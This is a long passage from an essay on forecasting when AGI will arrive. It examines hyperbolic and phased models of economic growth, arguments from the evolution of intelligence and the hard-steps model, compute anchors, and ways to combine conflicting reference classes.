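P(jump by some date) = P(AGI by that date) × P(jump by that date, given AGI)

Suppose you give a 5% chance to a jump in economic growth by 2050. If AGI would certainly cause one by then, your probability of AGI should also be 5%. If AGI has only a one in three chance of doing so, your probability should be 15%.

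### Three phases of growth

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes two million years of world output as a series of phases, each with its own constant growth rate. Hanson uses population estimates for early periods, because most people lived near subsistence and output grew roughly in line with population. His preferred version, revised in 2000, has three phases.

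| Phase | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

The date of 2020 looks odd because the model treats the Industrial Revolution as a very gradual transition. Output was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he expected the doubling time to fall to 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12% a year.

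The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time of output to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. To date the jump, Hanson assumes that output will double about as many times in the industrial phase as it did in an earlier one. He also uses the growth of animal brains before humans as a comparison, a period when maximum brain size doubled about 16 times.

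| What Hanson counts | Next phase, judging by earlier economic phases | Next phase, judging by brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| World output, in a version with four phases | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
| World output, in the three-phase version | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| Only the industrial part, from 2020 | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

Three of these dates have already passed, and in 2008 Hanson wrote that we seemed overdue for another transition. But the forecast rests on only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. If the lengths of all three phases came from the same distribution, the industrial phase had a one in three chance of outlasting both others. It has now done so, and we can't infer from two shorter phases how much longer it will last.

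The dates in the bottom row depend on output doubling every 6.3 years from 2020. Output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, and at that pace the earliest date moves from 2067 to the 2160s.

Hanson also tested what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-phase version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-phase version predicted 22-fold growth and put the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that his timing estimates were less reliable than his growth-rate estimates. In the abstract of his December 2000 revision, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new phase within a century.

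### Growth that reaches infinity

Another way to read the same history is as one continuous acceleration. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fits a single equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Leaving out its random part, Roodman's comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* gives it as

g = s·y^B

Here *y* is output, *g* is its growth rate, and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential and the rate never changes. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. The increase in output per year is the growth rate times output, so

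dy/dt = s·y^(1 + B)

Dividing by y^(1 + B) and adding up over time gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − B·s·t

where y₀ is output at the start. The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at a definite time. Since y^(−B) can be zero only if *y* is infinite, output becomes infinite at

t = 1/(B·s·y₀^B) = 1/(B × current growth rate)

Economists call this hyperbolic growth. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46% and makes the next doubling about a third shorter. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14, then 9, then 6, and infinitely many doublings fit into 63 years.

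To explain why *B* might be above zero, Roodman describes an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Twice as many equally productive workers and factories would double output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, because everyone can use the same idea at once. Output is now four, so the economy can invest four times as much in the next generation. Each input then rises from two to six, and output rises to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation.

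*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out, however, that growth can be faster than exponential without output becoming infinite by any particular date. For example, if the growth rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of output, growth would keep accelerating but output would be finite at every date. Whether there is an explosion date therefore depends on the form of Roodman's equation as well as on the historical record.

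Nobody believes that output will become infinite. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, announced that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, and population growth has roughly halved since its peak of 2.1% in 1968. Roodman responds that a model can be useful within some range and fail outside it. For example, new ideas take time to spread, which rules out infinite growth but not very fast growth. When he adds natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the model's output shoots up and then collapses. He therefore treats the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run, whether toward explosive growth or collapse.

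### A median of 2047

Wars, plagues and inventions have repeatedly knocked growth off any smooth curve, so Roodman adds random shocks whose effects carry forward. A plague that shrinks the economy, for example, also slows its later growth. He had hoped that this would make the explosion merely possible, but in the fitted model it is practically certain. Starting from output in 2019, the median date for infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. (Starting from 10,000 BC, the median is 1527.)

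To test the model, he repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given date and checked where the next figure fell among the simulated outcomes. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so the economy grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicted. Output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 was between the 20th and 30th percentiles. Each of these misses is small, but if the model is right, four results in a row below the 30th percentile should happen less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴). This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence against the model, because we chose the 30th percentile as the threshold after seeing the results.

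The model's median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%, but the recent trend was about 3%. Without the random shocks, the model projects that economic output becomes infinite in about 2046 if growth in 2019 was 7%, and in about 2080 if it was 3%. If growth stays at 3%, the projected date gets a year later every year.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) therefore built a variant that starts from the world's actual growth rate. He asks when output will first grow by more than 30% in a year, which he calls explosive growth.

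| Model | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | 2034 | 2043 | 2065 |
| Davidson's variant | 2035 | 2082 | 2870 |

The two models' medians are 39 years apart, but both give roughly a 10% chance of explosive growth by the mid-2030s. That figure is probably too high now, because both models use data only up to 2019 and growth would have to rise about tenfold in less than a decade. Giving less weight to ancient data moves the median of Davidson's variant to about 2090, and the date by which it gives a 10% chance to 2040.

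### Steady acceleration or a few jumps?

All these models depend on estimates of how fast the ancient economy grew. Garfinkel (2020) traced some of these estimates to their sources in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He was testing the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

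Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost nothing to show that this continued an older trend, and he thinks a single transition fits the evidence at least as well. If he is right, we can't predict when AGI will arrive by extrapolating a long-run acceleration in growth, because there was no such trend before about 1500.

Davidson replies that errors in the ancient data hardly affect the forecast. When Roodman moved all his data points to the top or bottom of their plausible ranges, the median date changed by less than five years. Davidson also dropped the early data. The model still gives a better than even chance of explosive growth by 2100 when the data start in 1300, but not when they start in 1600.

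A stable date doesn't show that the model is right, because growth was certainly slower in ancient times than it is now, and this kind of model predicts an eventual explosion when fitted to any series that speeds up. Davidson accepts this and says the true growth rate may have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to 1600.

Roodman objects that Garfinkel mostly tests whether *B* equals 1, as Kremer claimed, although any value above zero leads to infinity. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel that a model with three separate exponential phases needs more parameters than Roodman's and fits the period since 1500 very badly, even though that period has the best data. Growth kept rising for several centuries instead of moving quickly from one level to another. Garfinkel can answer that a single transition may be slow, and he thinks growth before 1500 most likely followed no neat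 pattern.

Kremer has one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on ancient growth rates. He compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BC. Their ranking by population at that time exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. This supports the idea that more people produce more inventions, but the regions may differ in many other ways, and the match doesn't establish the value of *B*.

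Roodman now grants that growth may speed up in episodes, and that all of the episodes may be in the past. He adds that jumps are no reason to expect growth to stay steady, since Hanson's model also has jumps and predicts a very large one. That is fair, but it leaves Hanson's two transitions as the only evidence on timing. Garfinkel's critique therefore weakens the 2047 date more than it weakens the possibility of a jump.

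### The fall in fertility

Through most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop drives the acceleration in Roodman's model. In the richest countries it broke down around 1880, when families began having fewer children as they became richer. Davidson thinks this is the main reason growth there stopped accelerating.

Another explanation is that ideas have become harder to find. Davidson thinks this mattered less, because in several standard models growth would have kept accelerating anyway if population had kept rising with output. He admits the cause remains uncertain.

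If he is right, AGI could restore the loop, because a richer economy could build more AI systems, which would have more ideas. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly argues that an economy can accumulate more computing power per person but not more brains per person. The long acceleration before 1880 would then be a guide to what happens after AGI arrives.

But on this explanation, we can't use the historical trend to predict when AGI will arrive. If growth will take off only once AGI exists, extending the old curve to 2047 assumes that AGI will appear in time to keep growth on it. Davidson instead derives his growth forecast from a forecast about AI. He gives AI that can replace human workers more than a 30% chance of arriving in time to cause explosive growth this century, multiplies this by a chance of more than one in three that it would do so, and gets more than 10%. (In an appendix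 he puts his overall figure at about 30%.) His evidence for the first number includes a survey of AI researchers, an estimate of the computing power that human-level AI needs, and the trial-counting framework from his other 2021 report. Anyone who used his growth forecast as evidence about AGI would be counting these sources twice.

### A century and a half near 2%

Most economists start instead from the record of output per person in the United States, which has grown by just under 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, cars, computers and the internet. None of these caused a lasting acceleration. In one survey of forecasts to 2100, every expert was at least 90% sure that average growth in output per person would stay below 5% a year. But the experts were shown data only for the twentieth century and weren't asked about AI.

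The rule Sevilla and Erdil propose gives a rough idea of how much confidence this record justifies. If the trend has lasted 156 years, the chance that it ends within the next ten years is 10/(156 + 10), or 6%, and the chance that it ends by 2100 is 32%. The chance of a jump in growth is lower, because the trend could also end in a slowdown. If the two are equally likely, the chance of a jump is 3% by 2036 and 16% by 2100.

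There is good reason to expect economic growth to fall below its long-run trend. In the growth models Davidson finds most convincing, steady growth requires the number of researchers to keep rising exponentially. The United Nations expects population growth to slow this century, so these models predict that economic growth will also slow without AGI.

People also object that no country has ever grown by 30% a year, and that even China never sustained more than 10%. Davidson answers that someone in 1750, who had never seen growth above about 0.3% a year, could have wrongly ruled out 3% by the same argument. This shows that growth can exceed past records, but it doesn't make that likely at any particular time.

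For the next ten years, the 156-year record of steady growth is a better guide than Roodman's model, because its data are good and the model has overestimated growth for decades. The case for relying on it is weaker for the rest of the century, because 156 years is not long compared with the period over which the growth rate has changed a hundredfold.

We can't learn much about AGI itself from either argument. If a jump in growth has a 3% chance by 2036 and AGI has a one in three chance of causing one by then, the implied chance of AGI is 9%. If AGI would certainly cause a jump by then, the implied chance is 3%. Building factories, complying with regulations and running experiments could all delay AGI's effect on growth, so a forecaster can expect ordinary growth until 2036 and still give AGI a reasonable chance of arriving by then.

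### Recent work on AI and growth

Recent forecasts disagree about the size of AI's effect on growth as much as about its date. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scenarios that range from 0.12% of growth a year, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to the 30% or more that the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks possible by the end of the decade. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Hanson's paper as support for explosive growth towards the middle of the century. This shouldn't count as a second forecast because it relies on the same historical evidence.

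Other researchers have applied hyperbolic growth to AI software instead of the whole economy. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) starts from a version of Jones's research equation, which Davidson used to justify counting trials by researcher-years:

Ȧ = A^(1 − β)·E^λ

Here *A* is the level of AI software rather than AI technology in general, and *E* is research effort. A higher β means the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster, and a higher λ means extra effort helps more. If AI does all the research, effort rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). This is Roodman's equation with λ − β in place of *B*, so *A* reaches infinity if λ is greater than β. As Genewein and colleagues point out, physical limits and other frictions would normally slow such growth long before that, though nobody knows at what point.

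This process is hard to use for forecasting AGI because it begins only when AI can do all of AI research, which may require something close to AGI. The equation describes how fast software might improve after that point, but not when AI will reach it.

An acceleration would also be hard to spot in its early years. If growth started at 3% and followed Roodman's equation from now on, it would reach only about 3.6% after ten years. An economist could easily mistake that for an ordinary good decade.

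## What does the evolution of intelligence say about the difficulty of AGI?

Unlike any process in the earlier reference classes, evolution has produced general intelligence at least once, through blind variation and selection. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that engineers should therefore be able to produce it too, and before long. Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft.

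### The argument, premise by premise

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the argument into four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is not especially hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not especially hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

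They treat the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth. The third needs support from outside biology. Engineers have beaten evolution at speed and strength, but they still can't build a living cell from simple chemicals.

The fourth premise matters most for forecasting dates because it is the only one that mentions time. It is also doubtful, because the Sun has always been proof that fusion works, yet fusion power is still not available.

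In another version of the argument, engineers could succeed without being clever if their computers were fast enough to repeat the relevant part of natural selection. Both versions depend on the second premise, which is harder to defend than it looks.

### Every civilisation finds that it evolved

Imagine 10 billion planets with life. If intelligence evolves easily, say on one planet in ten, there will be about a billion civilisations. If it evolves on only one in a billion, there will be about ten. Either way, every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors. The ten civilisations in the second case would therefore be wrong to infer from their own history that intelligence can't be very hard for a blind process to produce.

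Philosophers call this an observer selection effect, and they disagree about how to correct for it. The self-sampling assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. If that group is all evolved intelligent beings, then 100% of them in either world find that intelligence evolved on their planet. The observation is equally likely in both worlds, so it shouldn't change your mind. (Gott's argument about the Berlin Wall also treats the observer as a random sample, but of moments in time.)

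Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours possibilities with more observers like you. You multiply the starting probability of each world by the number of such observers in it and then rescale. If all civilisations are the same size, this favours the easy world by a billion to ten, or 100 million to one.

| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Planets where intelligence arises | 1 in 10 | 1 in a billion |
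| Civilisations | 1 billion | 10 |
| Starting probability | 50% | 50% |
| After self-sampling | 50% | 50% |
| After adding self-indication | 99.999999% | 0.000001% |

In this example, self-indication gives the same answer as ignoring the selection effect and treating Earth as a planet picked at random. It therefore supports the second premise, but it has strange consequences. In Shulman and Bostrom's hard world, intelligence arises on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who accepts self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that we don't live in that world, even if all the other evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one. They should also be certain that there are infinitely many observers like them, if they initially gave this any chance of being true.

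Nobody has settled which assumption is right. Giving them equal weight raises the probability of the easy world from 50% to about 75%. This somewhat supports the argument from evolution, but much less than Moravec's comparison with flight suggests.

### Crows and octopuses

Even under self-sampling alone, you can learn how often a trait evolves if observers didn't need it in order to exist. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of the planets that have observers. Bats have it and human evolution didn't depend on it, so finding it on Earth favours 100% over 1% by 100 to one.

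Clever animals outside the human line provide similar evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows separated from the human line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

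Evolution got from a wormlike ancestor to fairly sophisticated animals several times, so this stretch probably didn't require extraordinary luck. Shulman's slides on the subject list three ways to read the evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such an ancestor, or there may be a hard step between crows and people. Or the ancestor may have had an unusually good design for a nervous system, which all its descendants inherited.

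The last possibility is hard to rule out. Eyes have evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins and some control genes that a common ancestor already had. Animal brains may likewise share some lucky feature that nobody has noticed. Crow intelligence might also be impossible to build on, just as a chess program can't become a general reasoner by getting better at chess.

The absence of a second species with human-level intelligence is weaker evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve than it seems. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to develop technology may prevent others from doing so, and humans have already driven many species to extinction.

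### Why hard steps look evenly spaced

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligent life is rare. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion, so people appeared late in its habitable lifetime. Carter saw no reason for the typical time needed to evolve intelligence to be close to the habitable lifetime of a planet. If the typical time were much shorter, people should have appeared early. If it is much longer, intelligence evolves on only a few lucky planets, and usually late, as it did on Earth.

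Carter suggested that the delay came from a few hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the whole habitable period. Suppose there are *n* of them, which must happen in order, and let *L* be the length of the habitable period. Step *i* has a constant rate λᵢ, and its average wait, 1/λᵢ, is much longer than *L*. The probability density for waits of t₁, t₂, … tₙ is the product of the terms

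λᵢe^(−λᵢtᵢ)

Within the habitable period λᵢtᵢ is tiny, so each exponential is close to 1 and the density is roughly λ₁λ₂…λₙ. This is the same for every timetable that fits into the period. Adding up over all of them gives

P(all n steps in time) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × Lⁿ/n!

Dividing the first result by the second gives the density given success, which is n!/Lⁿ because the rates cancel. Making a step a thousand times harder makes success a thousand times less likely, but doesn't change when the step happens on the planets that succeed.

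The steps then fall like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *L*. They divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps with an average length of *L*/(*n* + 1), including the gap between the last step and the end. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson, 1998) reached the same result for steps of differing difficulty and illustrated it with a burglar who has an hour to pick five locks. ak1089 simulated a half-hour version 200 million times in *Five Locks*. In the successful runs, the three hardest locks took an average of 372, 457 and 460 seconds, although the last would normally take ten times as long as the one before it.

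The time remaining therefore gives a rough count of the hard steps. If Earth has 1.1 billion years left out of 5.5 billion, *n* + 1 is about 5, so *n* is about 4, which is also Watson's (2008) best guess. Carter first proposed one or two steps, when people expected Earth to stay habitable for much longer. He later raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

If evolution needed n hard steps, the chance of finishing them at least 1.1 billion years early is 0.8ⁿ. That is 21% for seven steps but about one in five billion for 100, so evolution can't have needed hundreds of hard steps.

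The timing of the hard steps matters for AGI because engineers don't have to repeat early ones such as photosynthesis. If there were five hard steps and the last was very recent, the chance that another occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated is only about 0.5%. The chance that another occurred since our common ancestor with octopuses is about 40%. The timing therefore makes two hard steps within the human line very unlikely, but it allows for one, perhaps language, and another earlier in the evolution of brains.

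### Luck or oxygen?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned Carter's argument into a Bayesian calculation. They fixed the number of transitions and used the fossil dates to estimate how long each would take on average. Their prior gave equal weight to every order of magnitude from a few minutes (about as fast as bacteria can divide) to 10¹⁹ years. They then estimated the probability that the transition rates are high enough to give an Earth-like planet a reasonable chance of producing intelligence.

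| Transitions | Belief in a chance above 1%, before using the dates | After | Belief in a chance above one in a trillion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 66% | 25% |
| Adding complex cells | 27% | 0.2% | 51% | 6% |
| Adding sexual reproduction | 18% | 0.03% | 39% | 1.4% |

The fossil dates count strongly against fast transitions, but they can't distinguish slow transitions from extremely slow ones, because observers would see similar dates in either case. The estimated rarity of intelligence therefore depends on the longest transition times the prior allows. In the model with three transitions, lowering that limit from 10¹⁹ years to about 16 billion years gives a 50% probability to rates at which intelligence has more than a 1% chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider limits that low unrealistic, but they accept that the self-indication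 assumption would reverse their result.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. People can live permanently only where oxygen is at least 53 to 59% of today's atmospheric level, and Earth has reliably had that much for only the last 9% of its history. On this view, complex cells, animals and people each appeared once the environment allowed it, and geology caused most of the delay.

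Mills and colleagues offer two explanations for why each step seems to have happened only once. The first species to make a breakthrough may have crowded out later ones, and other successes may have vanished without trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had turned bacteria into photosynthetic organelles only once, in the ancestors of plants and algae. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar about 100 million years ago, but only three of its photosynthetic species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plant. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would be able to tell that this step had happened more than once.

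Mills and colleagues grant that the five most popular candidates for hard steps are spaced fairly evenly, with the longest gap only two to three times the shortest, and they count this in the model's favour. But four random gaps would be that similar only about 10% of the time. Hanson and Watson had proposed even spacing as a test for hard steps, so people may have chosen these candidates partly because they were evenly spaced.

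Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which the last two transitions had to wait for oxygen. Fast rates became more plausible, but over 60% of the probability was still on rates that gave intelligence less than a one in a trillion chance. This result depends on the same very broad prior, so it doesn't refute the oxygen explanation. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model either. They suggest checking the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets for oxygen, which should be common there if they are right.

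Why intelligence took so long to evolve on Earth may matter less for AGI than for the search for aliens. If a lack of oxygen caused the delay, then the delay is little evidence of how hard brains are to design. Even if intelligence depended on luck, the unlikely steps may have been the origin of life or of complex cells, which engineers can also skip.

### Rerunning evolution on a computer

The version of the argument that relies on fast computers needs an estimate of how much computation evolution used. The best-known one comes from a 2020 report on biological anchors by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes how she built it. She assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any one time and that the average one did about as much computing as a nematode worm. Her total implies about 10⁴ FLOP per second for each, so

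10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The last factor stands for the time since the first neurons. Its value, about 320 million years, is too short, but a factor of two or three hardly matters here. According to *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022), Cotra treated the result as a likely upper limit on what AGI would need and gave it only 10% of the weight in her final forecast.

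Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate by counting neurons. They estimated that all the insects alive at one time have about 10²⁴ neurons, increased this to 10²⁵ to include other animals, and assumed a billion years of evolution. The resulting total roughly agrees with Cotra's if simulating a neuron takes 1 FLOP per second. Very simple neuron models need about 1,000 FLOP per second, which raises the total to 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, and a realistic electrical model needs 1.2 million FLOP per second.

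Sempere objects that Cotra counts only the computation inside nervous systems, when a computer would also have to simulate the animals' environment. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the simulated environment would have to be very realistic. They also expect large savings elsewhere, because much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and the same fatal mutations kept recurring. They say nobody knows whether the savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. That uncertainty makes 10⁴¹ only a rough estimate.

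The selection effect further weakens the evolution anchor as an upper limit, because the anchor counts the computation in one run of evolution that happened to succeed. As *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* explains, the expected computation needed to reliably repeat that result is the anchor divided by the chance of success. The limit rises only to 10⁴² in the easy world, where evolution succeeds on one planet in ten, but to 10⁵⁰ in the hard world.

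This correction should cover only luck that came after the first neurons, because Cotra's count starts there. If all the luck was in the origin of life, 10⁴¹ needs no correction. The octopuses and crows suggest that little luck was involved between the first simple brains and fairly clever animals, but they don't rule out luck in the origin of neurons or in the last step to human intelligence.

### From feasibility to a date

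Developers could not soon build a computer capable of even 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is about 200 trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4. If compute per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, a developer with $100 billion to spend could first afford such a run in the mid-2090s. That date indicates how late AGI might arrive if engineers found nothing better than brute force. Better methods could bring it forward by decades, and slower progress in chips could push it back, so it is a poor forecast of when AGI will arrive.

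The upper limit also affects forecasts that spread their probability across orders of magnitude. If the log-uniform model's range extended to 10⁵⁰ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹ and still contained 80% of the probability, its estimated probability of AGI arriving from 2027 to 2036 would fall from 21% to 13%.

The evidence that AGI is feasible is much firmer, because selection effects don't weaken it. Human brains exist, however lucky evolution was, so general intelligence is physically possible. This should reduce the probability that AGI is impossible, but the reduction changes near-term forecasts only slightly. For example, if a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of being impossible and a 7% chance of arriving by 2036 if it is possible, the overall forecast is 6.3%. Removing all doubt about feasibility raises it only to 7%.

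In 1000 BC, birds were already as good a proof that flight was possible as they were in 1900. Similarly, a forecaster in 1956 already knew that human brains produce intelligence, and Davidson used this fact in setting his lowest first-trial probability. Raising his numbers because evolution produced intelligence would therefore count the same fact twice.

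## How should conflicting reference classes be combined?

The estimated chance that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2036 depends heavily on which past cases a forecaster compares it with. In Davidson's framework, the estimate is about 7% based on earlier goals of AI research, about 4% based on mathematical conjectures, and, counting by calendar time, less than 0.2% based on transformations on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. AGI resembles each of these classes in some way, and the data don't show which resemblance matters most.

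Different reference classes can give different predictions for the same case, which philosophers call the reference class problem. The forum post *By what metric do you judge a reference class* gives the example of predicting whether a friend called Josh will enjoy a concert. Josh belongs to several classes, and the answer changes depending on whether you look at men, jazz fans or people born in Germany. The post points out that you can almost always find a class that gives the result you want.

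People usually treat the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects other theories of probability, including subjectivism, which, like Davidson, treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar argument about medicine. A doctor who calls a patient's risk a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the patient should affect it.

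According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer can check thousands of forecasts against what happened, whereas someone forecasting when AGI arrives will have at most one arrival to check against.

### Reference class tennis

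Suppose a sceptic compares AGI to fusion power, which researchers have pursued for 75 years without supplying any electricity grid. An optimist answers that AGI is more like champion-level chess and Go, which took about half a century each. The sceptic says that those were narrow goals, whereas AGI would transform society, and only two changes of that size have occurred in 12,000 years. The optimist replies that people are trying to build AGI, whereas nobody was trying to start the Industrial Revolution.

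Forecasters call this reference class tennis. Each player returns a true statement about some class, and neither has a reason to stop.

One suggested test is whether AGI differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other. If it does, the comparison is only an analogy. The test rules out some bad comparisons, but a very mixed class passes easily because its members already differ so much. Davidson's list of completed technologies includes both the atomic bomb and solar power, so AGI hardly stands out. But a class that varied is weak evidence of how long AGI should take.

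The exchange is more useful if the players look at why they reject each other's classes. Their replies raise the questions of how broad the goal is and whether anyone is working towards it, both of which are relevant to how hard AGI is. The players could then discuss how far each should move the estimate instead of looking for another class.

### Picking, averaging and setting limits

The simplest method is to choose the class closest to AGI and ignore the others. For Davidson, that class is technologies that a serious field set out to build. Even within this class, his conservative and optimistic estimates (1/300 and 1/50) give a 2.6% and a 7.8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 after 70 failures, a threefold difference.

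A narrower reference class should match the case in question more closely, but it contains fewer examples. In *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, Thorn (2017) argues that when the figures for a narrow class are vague, a broader class that contains it and has precise figures can often provide a precise estimate for it. This is less helpful for AGI, because the reference classes for AGI mostly overlap instead of fitting inside one another.

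Averaging uses every class and gives more weight to the more relevant ones. If the conservative estimate of 1/300 gets 80% of the weight and the 1/170 from mathematical conjectures gets 20%, the forecast is 2.9%. Reversing the weights raises it only to 3.7%. Replacing 1/300 with the optimistic 1/50, with the original weights, raises it to 7.0%. In this case the estimate for the main class matters more than the weights.

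Some reference classes provide only a limit, and it would be a mistake to average that limit as if it were an estimate. For example, the history of social transformations suggests that AGI's first-trial probability should be below 1/130, but not how far below. A forecaster can instead treat each class as a constraint and look for values that satisfy all of them. First-trial probabilities between Davidson's lowest plausible value of 1/3000 and this ceiling of 1/130 give a 0.3% to 4.8% chance of AGI by 2036.

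Davidson recommends weighing the constraints by relevance, formally or informally, and for AGI he does it informally. The upper end of his range, 1/100, is above the 1/130 ceiling. He allows this because he regards all his constraints as merely suggestive. That is reasonable, but it makes his central 1/300 a judgement made after looking at the classes, and another person could choose 1/150 from the same classes.

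### Averaging probabilities or odds

Suppose one method gives AGI a 1% chance and another gives it 20%. The ordinary average is 10.5%. You could instead average the odds, which are 99 to 1 and 4 to 1 against, usually by multiplying them and taking the square root. That gives about 20 to 1 against, or 4.8%, which is less than half the ordinary average.

The ordinary average is right when the two numbers come from rival accounts and you don't know which is true. Suppose a friend is equally likely to take the motorway, where she has a 1% chance of being late, or the coast road, where she has a 20% chance. Her overall chance of being late is 10.5%.

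Averaging odds makes more sense when two people have each judged the whole question and may know things the other doesn't. It gives a confident forecast more influence, because going from 20% to 1% takes much stronger evidence than going from 20% to 10%. But if any forecast is exactly 0%, the average is also 0%, so the method can't include the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. Davidson's rules are rival accounts of how AGI arrives, so he averages their probabilities.

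The same choice affects first-trial probabilities. The arithmetic mean of 1/1000 and 1/100 is about 1/182, while the geometric mean is about 1/316. Davidson's 1/300 is close to the geometric mean, although he didn't use a formula.

### Updating the weights

Davidson calls his set of weights on the rival rules a hyperprior, and he uses the example of a red button to explain why failures should change it. A coin toss decides whether the button has an 80% or a 1% chance of popping each time you press it. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If you press it and hear nothing, your confidence that the button has the 1% chance should rise from 50% to 83%, which lowers the chance of a pop on the next press to 14%.

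Someone who never updated the weights on different reference classes would hold inconsistent probabilities. Davidson gives the example of Alex, who thinks there is a 50% chance that a button pops on half of all presses and a 50% chance that it never pops. So he gives at least a 50% chance to no pops in the first three presses. But if he never updates, he gives each press a 25% chance of a pop, which implies a 58% chance of at least one pop in three presses. These probabilities add up to more than 100%, so someone could offer Alex a set of bets that he would accept and be certain to lose money on.

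For AGI, you might start with 45% on Laplace's rule, 45% on a first-trial probability of 1/300, and 10% on AGI never arriving. You would then update by multiplying each weight by the probability of 70 failures under that hypothesis and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

| Rule | Starting weight | Chance of 70 failures | Weight × chance | New weight | AGI from 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
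| Laplace | 45% | 1/71 = 1.4% | 0.6% | 1% | 12.3% |
| First-trial probability of 1/300 | 45% | 299/369 = 81% | 36.5% | 77% | 2.6% |
| AGI never arrives | 10% | 100% | 10.0% | 21% | 0% |

The new weights give a 2.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The starting weights give 6.7%, mostly because of Laplace's rule, which has a very poor track record.

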